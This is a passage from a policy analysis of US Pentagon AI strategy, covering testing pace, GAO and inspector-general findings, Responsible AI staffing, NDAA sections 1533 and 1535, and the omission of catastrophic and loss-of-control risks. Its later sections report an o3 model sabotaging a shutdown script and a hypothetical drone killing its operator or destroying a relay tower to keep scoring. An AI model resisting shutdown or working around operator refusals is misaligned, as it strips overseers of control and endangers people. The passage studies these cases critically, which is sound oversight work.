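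Task Force Lima, which Deputy Secretary Hicks set up in August 2023, reported its findings in the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). It listed hallucinations (fluent but false output), security weaknesses and "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the unsolved problems. It advised leaders to use generative AI only where it was well suited, and wanted the Pentagon to keep running pilots quickly, with test teams working inside them.

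The CDAO closed the task force a few months early, in December 2024, and opened a new office with $100 million to speed adoption. Breaking Defense (2024) took this to mean that the Pentagon considered the technology understood and safe enough to deploy. The task force's summary supports the narrower conclusion that the Pentagon knew enough to run careful pilots.

Recent error rates depend heavily on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, models invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time. The benchmark came out in April 2025, so its figures are too old to describe the models the Pentagon uses now, which may do much better. The figures are also a poor guide to other tasks, because a model that gets an obscure date wrong may still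 accurately summarize a report it is given.

For ordinary office work, testing at the pace Hegseth demanded is tedious but possible. An office can measure a model's error rate on its own work. Suppose it needs 99 percent of summaries to be free of serious errors, and a person takes ten minutes to check each one. One employee could check 299 summaries in about 50 hours, within the 30 days. Testing ten different tasks this way would keep three people busy for about a month.

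### Where fielding and correcting works

The 2023 strategy's cycle of release and correction is sound only where users catch errors before those errors do much harm. This is true of many military uses, but not of some of the most important ones.

| Use | Who notices an error, and when | Field first and correct later? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting memos | The writer, before sending | Yes |
| Suggesting engine repairs | A mechanic, if normal inspections continue | Yes |
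| Marking objects in drone video | An analyst sees false marks but may never see misses | Yes, while analysts still watch the video |
| Proposing battle plans | Staff, if they have time to check | In exercises, or alongside the old method |
| Ranking targets for quick strikes | Often nobody until after the strike | No |
| Choosing and attacking targets without an operator | Often nobody until after the attack | No |

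The video case can become unsound even if the software does not change. As analysts come to trust the marks, they may stop watching unmarked parts of the video, and then nobody reports what the model misses. Engineers would see fewer complaints and could easily conclude that the model had improved.

For the last two uses in the table, testers need evidence before the first real strike and again after each significant update, but they don't have to repeat every live trial each month. Automated tests can reject a bad update within days, and live trials can focus on conditions where the new version behaves differently. Troops can keep using the old version until testing is finished.

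Keeping the old version is a mistake if it is already failing. If a commander's recognizer finds 30 percent of targets in the jungle and a replacement finds 70 percent, a few dozen pictures from that jungle are enough to show that the replacement is better, and testers can run them in an afternoon. The commander doesn't need proof that the replacement is 99 percent reliable before switching, but so small a test would not justify letting either version choose what to attack.

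## Whether the promised testing and oversight was built

Automated tests, limits on use and staged releases all need trained people, written rules and someone with the authority to reject a bad system. The Pentagon began promising this kind of work in 2018, and outside reviewers have checked its progress several times since.

### The starting point in 2019

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, Congress asked for a study of the Pentagon's AI work. Jack Shanahan, then head of the JAIC, assigned it to RAND, a nonprofit research organization. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) drew on 102 interviews, 68 with federal officials and 34 with people in companies and universities. It concluded that AI testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", particularly for systems whose failure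 could cost lives.

RAND also reported that companies and universities had no finished test method either, and the people it interviewed couldn't predict which line of research would produce one. It would therefore be unfair to treat the Pentagon's lack of a method as a broken promise. The Pentagon had much more control over the money, staff, rules and authority it gave to testing and oversight.

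Tarraf and colleagues recommended that every funded AI project include a budget for testing. The Pentagon doesn't appear to publish how much of its AI spending goes to testing, so outsiders can't tell whether it followed the advice. CSET researchers looked through descriptions of military research in 2020 and found the word "trust" in only 11 of 287 AI projects. That is a weak measure of testing, since engineers can test a system thoroughly without using the word, and most of the Pentagon's guidance on AI testing came later.

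RAND found that the Pentagon had told the JAIC to spread AI across the department without giving it the visibility, powers or long-term money to do so. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, called the study "thorough and thoughtful", MeriTalk reported. He said the Pentagon would use it to field AI faster, which he called a "multi-generational task".

Tarraf and colleagues at RAND also expected office uses of AI, such as managing health records, to spread across the department within five years, and tools that support missions, such as Project Maven, within five to ten. They expected AI inside weapons mostly to take longer than ten. Maven reached every combatant command in about seven years, so adoption has roughly kept to RAND's schedule. But the estimates were conditional on sustained investment in testing over the same years.

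### What auditors found between 2022 and 2024

GAO's March 2022 review of the Pentagon's AI strategies made seven recommendations, and GAO has since closed six of them as implemented. But most of the recommendations asked for plans or guidance, and the Pentagon satisfied them mainly by issuing documents, including the 2023 strategy, a memorandum on common terminology and guidance on how to carry out the strategy.

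In one of the six recommendations, GAO asked for a roadmap for bringing users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI and part of the "common foundation" that the 2018 strategy had promised. The Pentagon wrote one but later stopped supporting the platform, telling GAO that other tools now met the same needs. GAO counted the recommendation as implemented. Ending support may have been sensible, but the case shows that a recommendation's closure can reveal little about what troops received.

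The seventh recommendation, to define which office does what, is still open. In September 2024, officials expected to publish a charter for the CDAO the next month and then a directive on everyone else's duties. The charter came out that November. In August 2026, officials were still working on the directive and on changes to the charter. They expected to finish by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation.

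In November 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported practical effects of this gap. An evaluation of how the CDAO governed and acquired AI found that a lack of policy had caused confusion between the CDAO and the chief information officer's staff. The inspector general worried that the Pentagon might not get AI's full benefits. Such confusion can also be a safety problem, because each office may assume that the other has checked a system. The inspector general made two recommendations, one of which the CDAO had already carried out by the time the evaluation was published.

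In June 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon also had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, although parts of it were already using the technology. Private companies told GAO that data rights deserve attention in contract negotiations. Testers also depend on those rights because they often need to see a supplier's training data.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon still had no rule requiring officials to record what they learned from AI purchases. For example, an office that discovered too late that its contract gave testers no access to a model did not have to warn the next buyer. The Pentagon agreed to change the policy.

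### Responsible AI in GAO's October 2026 review

The 2022 Responsible AI pathway allows the best comparison of promises with results, because the Pentagon divided it into 64 lines of effort and tracked their completion. In April 2026, nearly four years after publication, CDAO records listed 29 as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. That leaves 35 finished, or 55 percent.

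The Pentagon had planned to be further along. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares GAO's figures with the targets in a Pentagon management plan:

| End of fiscal year | Target | Lines of effort needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 56% | 36 |
| 2025 | 76% | 49 |
| 2026 | 84% | 54 |

In April 2026 the Pentagon was still one line of effort short of its September 2024 target. To meet its last target by the end of September 2026, it would have had to finish 19 more in about five months.

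Every line of effort counts equally in these percentages, though naming a Responsible AI lead takes only a memorandum and building a test tool can take years. Bureaucracy Times noted that the CDAO also had no measure of whether Responsible AI was working. The office could therefore have completed all 64 lines of effort without learning whether any system had become more reliable.

The Responsible AI Working Council, which was supposed to coordinate this work, held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Since May 2021 it had been the permanent forum where staff from across the Pentagon could discuss problems. Officials from four organizations told GAO that they had run into problems during that time that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight structure and had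 trouble finding out what others had learned. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was also understaffed. It had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by then, or 126 for each person in the division. At full strength, there would have been about 38 each. The division doesn't examine every use itself, but even ten people would have been a small team to support the offices that do.

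GAO also asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI use each. EconoTimes reported their answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten organizations |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
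| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | Four had none |

GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent hundreds. Some of the weaker answers may also be excusable, since an office with an early prototype might not yet know how it will monitor the finished product. The lack of matching requirements for four uses is harder to excuse, because Deputy Secretary Hicks had asked for such requirements in 2021.

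GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, so most of the weaknesses predate Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which ordered that speed come first. However, the case summaries include updates through March 2026.

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it deal with Responsible AI staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email. They are modest, since a charter could get the council to meet but neither recommendation would give anyone the power to keep an unreliable system out of service. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on similar problems.

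### What the Pentagon says it achieved

The Pentagon's most visible product is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released in November 2023. It guides project teams through questions covering each stage from the first idea to monitoring in use, and points to software and documents that help answer them. A team that has never built a machine learning system could save months by starting with it.

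Users described two practical limits of the toolkit to GAO. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where much targeting work takes place. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms, and teams can't make suppliers disclose what a model was trained on.

Use of the toolkit also seems to depend on each office's interest. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* asks offices whether they are "effectively leveraging" it and whether there is a clear line of accountability for AI outputs. Both are good questions, but they are part of a self-assessment, so an office that wants to move quickly can judge its own answers.

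The Pentagon made firmer progress on instructions for testers. In 2019 testers had almost no guidance written for learning systems, but by early 2025 they had the operational test manual and the developmental test guidebook. The Pentagon has also named Responsible AI leads across the department. According to GAO, CDAO staff now use policy "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare real uses of AI with existing rules to look for gaps and safety problems.

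Officials also defend the CDAO's move under the research and engineering chief in August 2025. Some analysts had warned that the move could bury AI work inside the bureaucracy. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said it had instead let his staff concentrate on the "execution of capability", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The rapid growth of GenAI.mil supports Mapes on delivery, but there is evidence that the move hindered oversight. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty Responsible AI posts while the restructuring continued.

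### The cut to the operational test office

Vacancies weakened the Responsible AI Division, but the Pentagon cut its independent test office deliberately. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that no law required. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

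Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and argued that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical weapons programs properly.

Hegseth left the Director's legal duties in place, and the services' own test organizations still run the trials. The remaining half of the staff could carry out those duties as well as before if the other half's work really was unnecessary. But work can be useful even if the law doesn't require it. For example, the office wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI, although no statute required that particular manual.

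The cut also came at a bad time for AI, because testers are still working out how to examine learning systems and can't rely on decades of experience as they can with aircraft. With half the staff and the same number of programs, each person has twice as many to follow and less time to learn. Nobody has yet shown that the cut made the testing of a particular AI system worse, and outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

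### What Congress required in section 1533

Congress responded to the lack of common standards with section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section requires the Pentagon to create a team, led by the head of the CDAO, to write one framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, compliance with ethical principles and "time periods for validating" models, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, which the 2023 strategy did not require.

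The law has firm dates:

- June 1, 2026: the Pentagon sets up the team.
- January 1, 2027: it names organizations to lead on particular areas of AI use.
- June 1, 2027: the team finishes the framework.
- January 1, 2028: the Pentagon completes its assessment of all "major" AI systems.
- December 31, 2030: the team closes and hands its duties to a successor.

The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. These duties come from a statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive them.

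Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) worry in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the authorization act, that the timetable is too slow for the technology. If companies release one important model a month, the Pentagon could field about 17 of them between the law's enactment and the deadline for the framework. However, a shorter deadline might have produced a worse framework, since the Responsible AI Division had only three people to write it. Congress could have required a simple check for high-risk uses in the meantime.

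The definition of a major system is a bigger problem. A system counts only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department and meets conditions on its purpose and the importance of the network it affects. Maven and a chatbot that drafts memos would easily have enough users, but a target recognizer with 40 operators would not, even though its mistakes could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The framework might still apply to systems with fewer users, but the law doesn't require the Pentagon to assess them by 2028.

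Congress also let the Pentagon choose the performance standards and didn't specify what happens to a system that doesn't meet them. The team must develop a process for reviewing and approving uses of AI. This process could give the team real power to refuse uses, or it could equally become a formality. The law describes the team's purpose partly as enabling the "rapid development or procurement" of models, so the CDAO will once again be responsible for both speeding up AI adoption and checking the systems.

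Congress chose a simpler form of oversight for autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the same act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and its duration, though the Pentagon can attach a classified annex. Congress can't stop a waiver this way, but it can learn of one in time to object.

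### Low priority, scarce specialists or reorganization

The Pentagon may have built less testing and oversight than it promised because its leaders cared more about other work, because it couldn't find enough specialists, or because it kept reorganizing the offices responsible. The order of events helps tell these explanations apart.

Reorganization delayed some of the rules. Creating the CDAO paused work on the guidance for buying AI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies says GAO* (2023). The CDAO's charter was only nine months old when the August 2025 move forced officials to start revising it. But reorganization can't explain why the working council stopped meeting in late 2024, almost three years after the CDAO opened and well before the move.

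Specialists were also scarce. RAND found in 2019 that the Pentagon had no clear way to develop or track AI talent and was competing in a very tight job market. The National Academies committee wanted the Air Force to appoint a separate chief for AI testing instead of giving the job to its existing AI head, because the work needed unusual expertise.

The Pentagon can't say how large the shortage is. In December 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. Officials planned to label those jobs in personnel records by September 2026 and finish the remaining steps by March 2027, but said they needed more money. Without this information, the Pentagon will struggle to move specialists to the programs that need testing most.

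A shortage of AI experts is a weaker explanation for the empty posts in the Responsible AI Division. CDAO officials attributed their doubts about filling the posts to restructuring, and seven people is a tiny number for an organization of about three million. Writing a council charter also doesn't require an understanding of neural networks.

The remaining explanation is priority, and the evidence for it is the strongest, though not simple. CDAO officials said the council lapsed because of other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk. Both were safety work, so the staff hadn't simply lost interest. They seem to have had too few people to do several safety jobs at once. Leaders could have given them more people. In December 2024, around the time the meetings stopped, the CDAO found $100 million for a new office to speed the adoption of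 generative AI.

Hegseth chose to cut the operational test office and explained why, so that decision needs no such inference. But the Pentagon was already giving oversight less attention than adoption before he arrived. The council stopped meeting in the last months of the Biden administration, under the Deputy Secretary who had created it.

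## Whether catastrophic and loss-of-control risks appeared

In its two public AI strategies, the Pentagon did not discuss AI that could cause mass death or that people could no longer control. It came close in a few places, and its advisers had written about both dangers by 2019.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as nuclear war. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Either can occur without the other. A payroll program that nobody could switch off would be out of control but unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while two air defense systems could start a war by doing exactly what their operators had asked.

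### A search of the two texts

| Word or phrase | 2018 summary | 2023 strategy |
|---|---:|---:|
| catastrophe, catastrophic | 0 | 0 |
| existential | 0 | 0 |
| general intelligence | 0 | 0 |
| nuclear | 0 | 0 |
| escalate, escalation | 0 | 0 |
| control | 0 | 4 |
| accident | 2 | 0 |
| miscalculation | 1 | 0 |

All four uses of "control" in the Department of Defense's 2023 strategy concern access to data or information. The word never refers to people's control over an AI system.

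For 2018, the search covers only what the Pentagon made public. The AI-related risks that GAO's auditors found in the full strategy may have included some catastrophic or loss-of-control risks.

### The nearest passages

The Department of Defense promised in 2018 to consider the "emergent effects" of AI systems that interact. Such effects could include a war that neither side wanted. Suppose an American system answers each attack with *a* times the force it receives, and an enemy system answers with *b* times. After *n* full exchanges, the force has changed by a factor of

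(*a* × *b*)ⁿ.

If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1.1, ten exchanges multiply the force by about 16. At two seconds per reply, that takes 40 seconds. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.9, ten exchanges reduce the force to about a third of its original level. A tester who examined only the American system would find no fault in either case, because the outcome also depends on *b*, which the enemy chooses.

The promise was broad enough to cover this example, but the Pentagon didn't mention enemy systems or escalation. Each side could also still switch off its own system if its leaders understood what was happening in time, so the example isn't loss of control in the usual sense.

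In a passage on research, the Pentagon promised international dialogue and joint research to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". Diplomats use "miscalculation" for a government's mistaken judgment of a rival's strength or intentions, which can start wars. Talking to the rival is a sensible way to address such mistakes, but it would do little about a machine that pursued the wrong goal.

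The summary also describes AI Next, a DARPA research campaign to turn computers from specialized tools into "partners in problem-solving". The Pentagon was therefore funding research toward more general systems, but the summary does not discuss whether these systems might need different safeguards from specialized tools.

In 2023 the Pentagon acknowledged that the "nonlinear evolution" of AI made the future hard to foresee, and it applied this observation mainly to budgets. It also expected early trials in operational settings to help "manage emergent risks", but did not specify which risks.

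The 2023 strategy also lists the "governable" principle, which provides for deactivating misbehaving systems. This is the closest either text comes to addressing loss of control, but it rests on the unstated assumption that a system won't interfere with its own off switch.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested this assumption in 2025. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that a script would shut it down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the script, although Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. The model had no weapons and did no damage, and it may have acted this way because it learned in training that finishing tasks earns rewards. An AI system that plans supplies or flies a drone could learn the same thing.

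### What JASON told the Pentagon in 2017

The Pentagon's research and engineering office had asked about these dangers before anyone drafted either strategy. It commissioned *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meant machines that could do any task a person can.

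Officials were interested in building AGI. In their request, they wrote that existing robots coped badly with open, uncertain environments and that the country had to develop the science of general machine intelligence to do better. They also asked about an open letter on AI that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed in 2015, and whether people could trust generally intelligent agents and verify that they would do what people wanted.

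JASON wrote that to most computer scientists, claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed". The fears were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was a small research area. The rapid progress was in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, and JASON thought this might help AGI only modestly. It also cited a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found that no machine had self-sustaining long-term goals and that nobody was likely to build one soon.

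JASON applied the same reasoning to weapons. It argued that "autonomy" can mean either the ability to follow complicated rules without help or the freedom to choose one's own purposes. Armed robots had some autonomy in the first sense, but JASON considered them "not even a small step" toward the second.

These arguments are about how soon AGI might arrive, and JASON did not argue that AGI would be safe. Based on its forecast, JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest and put more into AI that helps people do their jobs. That advice was reasonable in 2017. JASON had also heard from researchers who disagreed with one another, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had warned publicly about uncontrolled AI.

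JASON was less reassuring on the question about trust, replying that methods for verifying and validating AI agents were "immature". Weak agents can be harmless even if nobody can verify them, but people can't rely on that as the agents improve.

The forecast needed regular checking because, as JASON had told the Pentagon, AI's successes kept moving the boundary between AI and AGI. JASON recommended keeping experts who could track the fastest-moving areas. It had also found that progress remained specific to each domain. That was no longer true by March 2023, when a single language model could write code, summarize reports and answer questions about medicine and law.

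### The Defense Innovation Board's footnote

The Defense Innovation Board took loss of control more seriously in the 2019 supporting document to its ethical principles. In a footnote, the Board called concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" "not unreasonable" and gave this as its reason for the wording of the governable principle. The principle that Secretary Esper adopted in 2020 therefore came partly from a worry about loss of control, though he adopted it without the footnote.

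The Board considered whether the Pentagon should design AI systems so that people could disable them completely. It saw a problem with this, because the military already uses non-AI weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI could constrain the military. The comparison is limited, because an artillery shell lands within minutes and doesn't pick a new target on the way, whereas a learning system may keep running and changing.

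The Board also recognized that using an off switch can train a system to behave in unintended ways. For example, if trainers reward a patrol drone for the distance it covers and often interrupt it near a village, the drone may learn to avoid the village because interruptions reduce its reward, leaving a gap in the patrol. The Board called safe interruption "no easy task" for systems that keep learning, and cited research on training methods that avoid the problem.

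Its warnings about escalation were more detailed. Hurried development of poorly understood systems could produce a "flash war", a term modeled on the stock market's flash crashes, in which automated trades feed on one another. Political leaders usually need time to find a way out of a crisis, and fast machines might not leave them any. The Board suggested borrowing the stock market's solution, automatic circuit breakers:

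- limits on the type or amount of force a system may use
- separation between AI systems used in cyber operations
- several layers of authorization for some operations

In the example of the two systems that answer force with force, a limit on the total force the American system could use would make it stop firing even if the enemy's system continued.

The Board wrote that failures of deterrence could lead to "potentially catastrophic" escalation of a kind that does not exist outside the military. Neither strategy used the word "catastrophic". The Board's document came out too late to influence the 2018 strategy, but four years before the Pentagon published the next one.

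### Keeping a person in nuclear decisions

The Board also recorded a dispute about nuclear weapons. In August 2019 two scholars with ties to the Air Force proposed an AI-based American nuclear command system similar to Russia's Perimeter. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Robert Work and the JAIC's Jack Shanahan said publicly that month that they personally opposed deploying such a system.

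The Pentagon turned that view into policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Including actions that inform the decision is important because a president who sees only a false warning may deliberately make a terrible decision.

A person in the loop helps only if that person has grounds to doubt the machine and time to do so. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft even though its operators were in the loop.

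The 2023 AI strategy refers several times to the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon published together with the Nuclear Posture Review, but it does not repeat the review's nuclear commitment. The omission is easy to excuse, since readers would look for that commitment in the review. The United States also included a similar pledge in the February 2023 version of its political declaration on military AI, but dropped it from the November version.

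The commitment to human control of nuclear weapons does not cover the start of a conventional war. If automated air defenses or cyber weapons started one, a president with full control of the nuclear arsenal could still have to decide whether to use it in a war nobody intended.

### The spring of 2023

By 2023, the Pentagon was almost certainly aware of the public debate about powerful AI. In March, thousands of people signed an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asking companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter explicitly mentioned losing control of civilization as a possible risk.

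John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected the proposed pause on May 3. He said that potential adversaries would not stop if the United States did, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the agency in charge of the military's networks, called a pause a mistake for the same reason, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Leaders*. Sherman and another senior official did share concerns that people might use generative AI irresponsibly.

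In *Michele Flournoy Statement*, Flournoy argued to the Senate that stopping American progress in AI was both unwise and impossible, because the mathematics is available to everyone, many people have the skills, and curiosity and profit drive the work.

These are good arguments against a pause by one country, but they don't show that the danger is small. An official can oppose a pause and still fund research on keeping AI under control. A country that expects its rivals to press ahead has more reason to fund it, because in the race model competitors are most tempted to cut their precautions when the contest is close.

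Congress was also discussing military uses of language models. At a Senate hearing on April 19, defense contractors urged rapid adoption but conceded under questioning that haste carried significant risk, according to the Arms Control Association's *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI*. One witness, Josh Lospinoso of the security company Shift5, warned about data poisoning and spoofing, which are both ways of attacking AI systems. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, looked further ahead and wanted the government to require companies to report large computing clusters and models above a certain size, according to TechTarget.

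Later in May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone with orders to destroy missile sites. In his story, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

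News outlets reported this as a real simulation, but the Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to realize that this was a "plausible outcome".

To follow the story's logic, suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys and finds ten sites, but the operator forbids attacks on three.

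| What the drone does | Points with no penalty | Points with a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obeys | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and attacks everything | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower and attacks everything | 100 | 100 |

The penalty removes one bad plan without changing the bad goal. Trainers would have to reward the drone for respecting the operator's refusals, not just punish each workaround they discover.

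The episode is not evidence of how any Air Force drone has behaved. A drone could act this way only if it could work out what the operator's messages did, had the means to attack their source, and had learned in training that doing so was rewarded. Ordinary military drones in 2023 didn't meet those conditions. But an Air Force test official publicly described loss of control a month before Pentagon reviewers cleared the AI strategy for release on June 27.

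The Pentagon published the strategy on November 2. Three days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that required companies to report on their most powerful models. The order listed several dangers, including a model that could evade human control through deception. On November 1, the United States had joined other governments at Bletchley Park, in England, in warning that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Pentagon's strategy does not mention AI evading human control or causing catastrophic harm, and it does not use the term "generative AI".

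### Where the subject appeared later

Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI applied some of these concerns to defense and intelligence agencies. In it, he directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test leading models for dangerous abilities, including acting maliciously without human direction and automating the development of other dangerous models. A framework issued with the memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

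President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026 and replaced it with NSPM-11. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), NSPM-11 kept the earlier memorandum's language on human accountability but removed its layers of review before deployment. But its definitions of "steerable" and "controllable" AI come closer to addressing loss of control than any wording in the 2018 or 2023 strategies.

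*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the services.

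The committee must also assess how AI could affect commanders' oversight of their missions and people's ability to override the AI. This is close to a study of loss of control, though the law does not use that phrase or the words "catastrophic", "nuclear" or "escalation". It requires guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making, but only "to the extent practical".

Congress left AGI undefined in the act, and how urgent the work seems will depend on the definition chosen. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier version of the act defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across "most cognitive tasks". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM that requires this across "any task". The committee might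 decide that AGI had arrived or was about to if it chose "most", but could put off its hardest decisions for years if it chose "any".

The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months, so it should have met at least twice by early December 2026. But the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce meetings or publish minutes. The report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, and the Deputy Secretary must make the unclassified part public. That may be the first official account of whether the committee has met as often as required. The committee's mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

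The committee also works for leaders who have already taken a position on risk. Kraus notes that Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for weighing risks "as if we were at war". He doubts the Pentagon will apply the act's assessment framework as cautiously as its wording suggests, and the same doubt applies to this committee.

Harrigan (2026), a member of Congress, sought to go further in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which proposed a lasting AGI Preparedness Initiative in the next defense act. The Pentagon would define levels of AGI by dangerous abilities such as strategic deception, run war games about AI crises, and plan its response with AI companies and computing providers. It would also teach generals and admirals about AI "safety, alignment, and control". Yet much of the proposal concerns competition with China, and the Pentagon would also study whether to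 build AGI itself in a single secure project.

### Whether the omission was reasonable

Leaving out loss of control was excusable in 2018, given the state of the technology. The Pentagon's examples were software that analyzes images, predicts which aircraft parts will fail and handles repetitive paperwork. A model that labels trucks in photographs does not make plans that an operator might need to interrupt. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a research center that works mainly for the Pentagon, similarly limited its AI study to "Narrow AI not General AI".

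The strategies had less excuse for omitting catastrophic risk than loss of control, because narrow AI systems can contribute to a catastrophe. In *Catalyzing Crisis*, a CNAS primer, Drexel and Withers (2024) sorted the sources of AI catastrophe into four groups: new capabilities, technical safety problems, the way organizations build AI into complex systems, and the conditions under which developers work. For example, an early-warning network can fail badly because of how its parts fit together, even if every AI model in it does only one thing.

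Loss of control can occur without a general or hostile machine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) distinguished active loss of control, where an AI system works to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee properly, or trust the systems too much to try. The report's contributors disagreed about how likely loss of control was. For a headquarters that approves hundreds of targets a day, the passive kind is the more immediate concern, and it could develop with 2018 technology.

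Defenders of the omission can also argue that both strategies were meant to get the military to adopt AI, and that officials rarely list every possible disaster in a plan for buying and using equipment. This argument is more convincing for the 2023 document, which the Pentagon called an adoption strategy. In 2018 the Pentagon had promised attention to "long-term" AI safety, so it could reasonably have included a sentence explaining what that meant.

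Leaving the subject to other agencies also made some sense. The Commerce Department was better placed to test commercial models before release, and the Energy Department knows more about how AI might help someone build a nuclear weapon. A warning in a Pentagon strategy would probably have achieved little without an office, money or a deadline behind it. Auditors later found that the Pentagon was struggling to finish the Responsible AI work it had already assigned.

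But strategies do influence research. The 2018 summary made explainable AI a priority and named DARPA as its funder. A similar line on keeping capable systems under human control would have given researchers something to cite when they asked for money. Such research takes years, so it should ideally start before the systems exist. JASON's advice to spend modestly on AGI would still have allowed a small program on controlling it.

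By 2023, the state of the technology was mostly no longer an excuse for omitting loss-of-control risks. Pentagon leaders were debating general-purpose models in public and had set up Task Force Lima to study them. Craig Martell pointed out that the strategy deliberately picked no particular tools, but the Pentagon could have addressed these risks without betting on any product or forecasting when AGI would arrive. It could have named an office to watch for certain abilities, such as carrying out long tasks without supervision or resisting shutdown, and said that it would review its rules if they appeared.

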